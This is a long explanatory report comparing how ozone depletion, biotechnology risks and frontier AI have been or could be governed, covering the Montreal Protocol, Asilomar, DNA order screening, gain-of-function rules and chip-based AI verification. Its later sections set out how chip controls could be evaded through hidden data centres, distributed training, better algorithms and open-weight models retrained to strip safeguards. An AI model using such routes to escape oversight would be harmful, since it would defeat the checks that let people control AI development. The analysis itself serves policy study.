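Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are non-toxic gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but world production recovered as other uses grew.

The companies that made CFCs also began by disputing the science. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a safer gas. It resumed the research in 1986 and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. That year the industry's lobby group agreed that international rules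 should limit production growth.

Evidence of danger had become much stronger by then. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The manufacturers also had commercial reasons to change their minds. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs, and under a purely American law, the manufacturers would have lost customers to European competitors. A treaty would bind those competitors as well. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company had a good chance of leading the market in substitutes. In March 1988, after a large scientific review linked the damage to CFCs, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

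The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts alone.

The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. It also restricted trade in products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, so a country that wanted to export these to members had to join or make them without CFCs. Such restrictions also benefit members by keeping production from moving abroad, so a threat to impose them is more credible than a threat that only punishes.

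The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still refused to sign it in 1987. They had hardly caused the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the additional cost of switching to substitutes, and both countries joined the protocol within two years. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

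A payment like this can make a treaty benefit every country, including poor ones that would otherwise have no reason to want it. Suppose that in the ten-country example each cut is worth 3 to each of five rich countries and 1 to each of five poor ones. If all ten act, each rich country gains 20 and each poor one gains nothing. A trade penalty could still force the poor countries to join, but they would be no better off than without a treaty. If each rich country pays 5 to a different poor one, each rich country gains 15 and each poor one gains 5.

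The members have also tightened the rules repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to 1996. They can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, without sending a new treaty to each parliament. This let them start with a modest cut and make deeper ones as the science improved and substitutes became cheaper.

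The system can also detect cheating, though this can take years. In 2018, researchers led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. A hidden laboratory or weapons workshop might never release anything that monitoring stations could detect.

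### What Kyoto lacked

Barrett argues in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it changed what was in each country's interest. Its trade restrictions made it costly to stay out, and its fund made it worthwhile for poor countries to join. Kyoto set detailed targets but did neither effectively. Countries outside it benefited from members' cuts without having to make their own, and members that found their targets too expensive could leave.

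The law professor Cass Sunstein put more weight on what the United States stood to gain. In a 2007 article, he cited an American government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3,600 billion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut its use of CFCs, the estimated benefits to the United States were about $1,400 billion. For the Kyoto Protocol, he cited an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that it would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of $12 billion.

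All these figures depend on guesses about the distant future, and later research has considerably raised estimates of the damage from climate change. But the gap is too wide for even large errors to close. On ozone, the United States gained more from its own cut than the cut cost, unlike the ten countries in the example.

American self-interest explains why the largest producer pushed for a treaty, and why it would have had reason to act without one. It does not explain why China and India joined after first refusing, for which the fund and the trade restrictions are a more convincing explanation. The same design would have been harder to apply under Kyoto because energy goes into almost everything that countries trade. Restrictions strong enough to change a large emitter's behaviour could have started a trade war, while a ban on trade in CFCs affected a few industries.

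### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate negotiators often refer to thresholds, such as the warming at which an ice sheet would start an unstoppable collapse. A threshold could help countries cooperate, since each has less reason to free ride if its own failure to act could cause the disaster. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea with students in an experiment published in 2012.

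The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips, of which ten cost €0.10 apiece and ten cost €1 apiece. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip contributed. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. The fair share was 15 chips, which cost a player €6. If a group was on course for exactly 150, a player who held back one €1 chip would save a net €0.95 but lose €15.

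Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. The usual payment adds €0.05, so the ten players together gain €2 per chip, and the group does best if everyone contributes all their chips. But a player who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets back only €0.20, so each player does better by not buying one, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

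Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost inevitable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which some groups knew only to be between €10 and €20, did much less harm.

Better science would help only if it narrowed the uncertainty enough. Let *R* be the width of the range in chips. An expensive chip pays for itself when

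15/*R* + 0.05 > 1,

which means that *R* must be below about 16. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would make no difference to a selfish player. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found a marked change in behaviour on either side of such a dividing line.

The players were students risking a few euros for a few minutes, while governments have to think about voters, industries and the coming decades. But the result still gives reason to doubt that warnings about tipping points will be enough to make governments act. The 1.5°C limit is a political target, and scientists cannot say exactly at what temperature an ice sheet becomes unstable. Negotiators in Montreal did not know of a precise threshold for ozone either, but they succeeded by giving countries other reasons to act.

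### Policy or the problem itself?

| Difference | Ozone | Climate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A small number of chemical companies | Almost every household, farm and factory | The problem |
| Largest emitter's gain from acting alone | Far more than the cost | Less than the cost on the estimates of the time | Mostly the problem |
| Substitutes | Ready within about a decade | Decades of work, still incomplete | Both |
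| Penalty for staying out | Restrictions on trade with members | None under Kyoto or Paris | Policy, though harder to apply to energy |
| Help for poorer countries | Covered the agreed extra cost of switching | Far short of the cost | Both, because the sums are so much larger |
| Tightening the rules | A vote can bind all members | Each country decides for itself | Policy |

Governments probably acted early on ozone because it was an easier problem, and almost every country followed because of how the treaty was designed. But policy also changed how hard each problem was. DuPont stopped working on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed when it seemed likely. Similarly, German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy created a mass market for solar panels, and the cost of solar power fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Cutting emissions now costs a country much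 less than it did when negotiators met in Kyoto.

Some governments are also trying to copy the trade restrictions. Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with a carbon price should form a club and put a small tariff on all imports from countries outside it. In January 2026 the European Union began charging importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge protects European manufacturers from competitors that pay no carbon price. But it penalizes countries without a carbon price much less than Nordhaus's tariff would, because it doesn't apply to most imports.

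A later agreement on refrigerants suggests that the makeup of the industry matters more than the type of harm. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut their use of HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades, with the same kinds of trade restriction and financial help. American manufacturers supported the deal because they already had newer substitutes to sell. The US Senate, which had rejected the terms of Kyoto before anyone signed it, approved the Kigali agreement in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. HFCs contribute to climate change, as carbon dioxide does, but they are made by a few companies that could profit from replacing them.

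## How well did biologists and biotech firms police themselves?

Officials have less to count or lock up in biology than in CFC production or nuclear weapons programmes, so more depends on the restraint of scientists and their suppliers. CFC makers needed large factories and a bomb programme needs uranium, but biologists work with organisms that copy themselves, methods that anyone can read in a journal and equipment that gets cheaper every year.

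### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in some animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In April 1974 Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, it recommended that scientists temporarily stop the most dangerous experiments and hold a conference on what to do next, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up a committee to draft safety rules. Many researchers protested when the committee published these recommendations in a letter that July, but all of them observed the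 moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed to resume recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few would remain off limits. In 1976 NIH, a public funder, issued guidelines based on the biologists' proposals and enforced them by making compliance a condition of its grants. A scientist who broke the rules could lose funding, as Martin Cline of the University of California did after he tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980.

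Restraint was fairly easy in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and there were no products to sell yet. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing would have exposed the violation. The moratorium also lasted only seven months, so researchers gave up much less than a firm would by giving up a market.

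These conditions soon changed. In 1976 the biochemist Herbert Boyer, a pioneer of recombinant DNA, and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded the biotech company Genentech. The next year, a university team competing to isolate the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, although many promised to follow them. Congress debated several bills to cover companies but passed none. In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that a conference like Asilomar would be harder to repeat because many scientists now had ties to companies.

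Critics object that most of the people who judged whether the research was safe enough wanted to do it themselves. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls them "an elite group". Residents near the laboratories had no say at Asilomar, but in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of citizens reviewed them. Asilomar's organisers restricted the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

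NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as scientists concluded that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to pause, but it offers little evidence about whether a pause would hold if the danger were real and the delay expensive.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories now buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2002, researchers in New York reported that they had built a working poliovirus from DNA they had bought this way, which meant that suppliers might be able to block attempts to make dangerous viruses.

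A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer seems legitimate. It then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. Experts have to examine the doubtful cases because a match can have an innocent explanation. Vaccine researchers also need these sequences, and dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.

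In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. None wanted to be the company that had supplied a terrorist, and a disaster would have damaged the whole industry's reputation. The government was also taking an interest, and that November the US health department published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The final version came out in 2010 as voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

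The consortium has said that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but it cannot bind companies that don't join. Customers may also have to take a member's word that it complies. For example, in *Sequence Screening*, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron attests to its own compliance and promises to update the statement if that changes. Responsible Care relied on similar self-assessments in its early years.

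Screening also puts careful firms at a disadvantage. Suppose an average order sells for $200, screening flags one in twenty orders, and an expert spends an hour reviewing each flagged order at a cost of $80. Screening then costs $4 an order, or 2 percent of the price. If better machines cut the price to $40 but experts cost the same, screening takes up 10 percent of the price, and a supplier that skips it can undercut its rivals by that much. Like the two careless firms in the earlier table, suppliers could all be better off if a regulator made everyone screen. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole domestic market.

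Tests have found serious gaps in how DNA suppliers screen orders. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and received it by post. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of a dangerous virus. The researchers had designed their orders to probe for weaknesses, so suppliers would probably fill clumsier requests less often, but screening is meant to stop people who try to get past it.

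Firms did better when researchers warned them privately about a flaw. In computer tests reported in *Science* in October 2025, screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, though nobody showed that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Firms that already want to screen can cooperate voluntarily to fix software faster than a regulator can write a rule.

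Incomplete coverage does more damage in screening orders than in pollution control. If factories responsible for 90 percent of a pollutant install filters, the air gets much cleaner. But a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and catch 90 percent of dangerous orders. They would catch 72 percent of dangerous buyers who pick a supplier at random, but none who know which suppliers to avoid. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Their employer, the funder Sentinel Bio, hopes that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030.

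### Turning screening into a rule

The United States first tied screening to public money. In 2024 the White House published a framework for suppliers to researchers with federal funding, but President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. On 5 November 2026, well over a year after his deadline, the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

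- Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
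- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software, which should reveal more than a firm's own attestation. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much so quickly, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules for overseeing synthetic DNA", 2026).

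Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding may still buy from anyone. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to customers without federal funding has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a security non-profit, wants Congress to cover every supplier and points out that a future president could revise the policy. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory for all suppliers to American customers, with audits and simulated attacks. The heads of several AI companies and others called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June 2026, but Congress had not passed such a law when the new policy came out.

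European governments have also moved towards requiring screening. In October 2024 the British government issued guidance that asks suppliers to screen but doesn't oblige them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory as part of a wider biotechnology law, which the European Parliament and member governments must approve.

China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so rules in the West would leave a large part of the market uncovered. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could persuade foreign firms to screen without a treaty. A supplier that does not want American customers can ignore this incentive. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly, but they applied to whole countries.

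### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some researchers give a pathogen new abilities, hoping to prepare vaccines or to learn which natural changes could start a pandemic. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research fear that an accident could itself cause a pandemic.

In 2011, two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this work in January 2012, extended it to a year, and then ended it although other scientists still objected. As at Asilomar, the researchers who did the work decided when to resume it.

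The government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced case-by-case reviews. Over the next five years, the department's review committee considered only a handful of projects, partly because the funding agencies decided which ones to send. NIH both promoted this research and helped decide when it needed extra scrutiny, a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

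Officials replaced the review rules in 2024, and President Trump ordered another replacement in May 2025. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is substantially likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The new policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains.

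Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy. If it might, a single independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to 25 percent of the statements that a project falls outside the policy. Repeat checks helped make Gujarat's auditors honest, but a judgement about what an experiment might produce is harder to check than a pollution reading.

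Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University accuses the government of trying to discourage all research on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of the broad wording because no one could list every danger in advance.

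Officials already show signs of over-caution. Of the 40 projects they suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Those projects remain suspended until agencies issue their guidance and the new review body exists. The loss of potential treatments may outweigh the reduction in risk, whereas halting work on a fast-spreading flu virus could easily be worth the loss.

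A university that takes federal life-science money must also report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. A company or foundation laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though it must register under the Federal Select Agent Program if it holds listed pathogens or toxins. According to Legis1, a Congressional Research Service report of July 2026 found no other single federal law that enforces biosafety and biosecurity. The new policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would take another law. Grant conditions covered most recombinant DNA research in 1976, but investors now pay for much of the research in biotechnology.

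### Two treaties against weapons

Grant conditions also do not restrain a government that wants biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, make or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it created no body to inspect for violations. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

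The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that took formal custody of the treaty, broke it from the start. When Soviet biologists attended Asilomar in 1975, their government had already set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in plants that could be passed off as vaccine or pesticide factories.

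In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Researchers later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations lay in a line downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

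Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. American drug makers had raised similar objections to intrusive visits.

Chemical companies, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Their American trade association, which also ran Responsible Care, helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, then urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the association warned that staying out could cost American firms $600 million a year in sales.

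The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and commercial plants. In 2023, its inspectors finished confirming the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, roughly 72,000 tonnes. They could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, much as China had shielded North Korea.

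Copying this system for biology would be difficult. Chemical inspectors can compare a plant's purchases with its output, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can remove a tiny sample without leaving a gap in its accounts, then grow as much as it wants. Inspections could also expose drug companies' strains and methods, which are often their most valuable secrets. Even so, inspectors who could visit plants and question staff might have noticed an operation the size of Biopreparat, though they would be much less likely to find a few people in a small laboratory.

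## Where do the nuclear and climate comparisons fit AI, and where do they fail?

An AI model is even easier to copy than a microbe, but training a leading one takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. People who want an international agreement on AI therefore often use nuclear governance as an example. Others compare AI with climate change, because companies profit now from activities that may harm people elsewhere later.

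| Feature | Nuclear technology | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None, since fossil fuels are plentiful | Advanced chips from a few factories |
| Ease of detection | Material leaves traces that inspectors can sample | Fuel records and air measurements reveal most emissions | Large data centres are visible; small ones and software are not |
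| Developers | States at first, later utilities too | Mostly companies, some of them state-owned | Mostly private companies |
| Copying after release | Plans spread, but each bomb needs new material | Does not apply | Free and permanent once a model is public |
| Agreement about the danger | Strong for weapons, weaker for power stations | Strong among scientists | Experts disagree about the largest risks |
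| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Months to a few years |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and medicine | Energy for almost everything | Almost any work done on a computer |
| Who gains and who is harmed | Armed states and power users gain; people anywhere could die in a war | Fuel producers and users gain; poor countries and later generations suffer most | Developers and users gain; victims may live anywhere |

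### Learning from a poor match

Hatz sorted 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history by the problem they address: how to govern a new technology, how rival powers should behave, which international institutions to build, and how to regulate safety at home. The works on domestic safety are fairly optimistic, because a country can adapt the licensing, liability and incident reporting it already uses for reactors. Those on international institutions often discuss an IAEA for AI, and most stress its limits.

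Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because the differences can be instructive. Nuclear inspectors measure material, but software has nothing similar to measure, so several of the works conclude that an AI treaty should control chips instead. Failures can be instructive too. Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project despite its strict security, so the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Their rivals would probably be close behind, and they would have little time to do it.

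This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a poor reason to copy nuclear institutions. If mismatches count as lessons, almost any comparison will yield some. Hatz also selected works that engage with a nuclear case, so the review cannot show whether aviation or medicine would offer more useful lessons. Anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI still has to show that AI has the features that made the IAEA work.

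### An IAEA for AI?

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues against governing AI like nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon requires special materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software with uses throughout society, and the spread of open models makes it difficult or impossible to contain. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do.

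Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training a model is a physical process, even though the trained model may be intangible. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would serve as the equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

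Belfield thinks advanced AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear material. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. These chips are also only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would leave most computing unaffected.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Afina and Lewis are mainly concerned with software that people already have, and Belfield with how it is made. Timing also partly explains their dispute about evidence. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023, before government institutes began testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Belfield expected such tests to show how serious the risks were. In any case, Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders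 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of those involved thought the spread was unstoppable, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority.

Belfield's proposal is weaker on China. He expects an agency of American allies to be more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would be less like the NPT, which both superpowers joined, than like CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. China could object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, that the rules protected an American lead. Belfield answers that American export controls already denied China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to obtain them. That would be an improvement for China only if its officials believed that compliance would bring them the chips.

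Afina and Lewis would rather model AI oversight on the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. This would still be state oversight, since the agency can keep a product off the market. But requiring approval before release would do little about a model that was stolen from its developer or caused harm during testing.

Afina and Lewis suggest an international body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the evidence for governments. The climate record suggests that this would not be enough, because greenhouse gas emissions kept growing for decades after governments set up that panel in 1988. Better evidence can help countries agree on a danger, but it may not give any of them a reason to bear the cost of reducing it.

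### Different rules for different kinds of AI

A study from the research organisation RAND makes the choice of model depend on how AI develops. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one may suit it.
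- If it poses little risk, governments can mostly leave the rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the approach to genetic engineering, in which scientists and public bodies agree on norms. He warns against repeating the attempt to control encryption software.

The last case is the hardest, and Vermeer's own evidence gives reason to doubt that norms would be enough. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a precise method of altering DNA. He had broken Chinese regulations and ignored public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but the state had not prevented the experiment. Punishing someone for publishing a dangerous AI model would not retrieve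 the copies.

A single model can also change categories. It may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which only a few companies can afford, and then almost nothing to copy. If a government relies on training costs to limit who has the model, it has to act before anyone releases it.

Critics of the nuclear comparison also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that AI does not. Röhrlich replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. India, for example, called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Governments worked out the line through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they could do the same for AI. But the physics of the bomb stayed the same while they negotiated, whereas a line drawn for today's AI could be out of date within a few years.

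### What could inspectors count?

Chips are the best candidate for an AI counterpart to nuclear bomb material. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips in monitored data centres are not used for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

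Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, about 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number without a known owner to around a million. If each were as powerful as an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, a million would fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary small owners, but the records alone could not prove it.

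Inspectors can also look for the data centres themselves. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Inspectors cannot rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

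*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check on exported chips that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates three ways of checking a chip's location as highly effective: visiting the site, asking the owner at short notice to return some randomly chosen chips, and timing the chip's reply to a message from a trusted computer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of that computer. A late reply proves less, because a slow network could also cause it, and a chip in a warehouse cannot reply at all.

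Avellar and Grunewald rate none of the methods for checking what customers do with chips as highly effective. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but the same chip can answer a student's question or train a dangerous model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors measure data centres' power use, heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, to help distinguish running an existing model from training a new one.

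### What weakens control through chips?

Any agreement of this kind has to define how much computing is too much. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four limit the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The table shows how long a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would need to reach each limit if every chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. The last column assumes that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, close to the pace that Epoch AI researchers estimated for language models in 2024.

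| Training limit (calculations) | Proposals | Time to reach the limit now | Time to get the same result three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 | 3 days | Under 3 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | 1 month | 1 day |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 | 8 years | 3.5 months |

With the highest limit, a hidden site of this size poses little threat at first but a serious one after three years. A lower limit gives more protection against better algorithms, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. The draft treaty sets the lowest of these limits and would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, far too few for a satellite to detect. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on sales records, declarations and informants to find them.

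Belfield argues that suppliers keep their leverage because countries cannot stockpile chips, which newer ones soon make uncompetitive. This is true for a company that wants the best model, but a group that wants one particular dangerous ability may only need to wait until better algorithms let it develop that ability on its old chips.

Developers may also be able to spread training across several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model using computers on three continents, though it was far smaller than the leading models. If this becomes practical for large models, a developer could use many small sites that look like ordinary buildings. Belfield accepts that distributed training or big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

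Some of a model's ability also comes from how people use it after training. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training but might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model did more work on each answer. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so only the first version would cross the threshold. Inspectors who monitor data centres could still notice the extra work, because it also needs chips. But none of the paper's twenty methods for overseeing models in use is adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself.

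Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem. Once a dangerous model is public, chip controls can limit how many copies people run at once, but cannot stop people from running it. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the lag is still that short, restrictions on closed models alone would gain little time.

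Chips are therefore a more useful chokepoint for controlling the largest training projects than for controlling how people later use the trained models. Even for those projects, the advantage may last only a few years.

### How far is AI like climate change?

AI resembles climate change in that companies and countries can gain from activities that harm people elsewhere. A developer earns money as soon as it sells a model, while someone who loses their savings to AI-assisted fraud may never find out which model the criminal used. Countries can also free ride. Belfield worries that a country with lax rules could become a "compute haven", attracting developers as tax havens attract money.

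Oil company executives publicly doubted the science of climate change, but leaders of AI companies have often warned about the risks of their technology. In May 2023 several signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. They may still oppose rules that cost them money. OpenAI's chief executive was calling for an international agency at the time, but in June *TIME* reported that his company had lobbied European officials to weaken their AI law.

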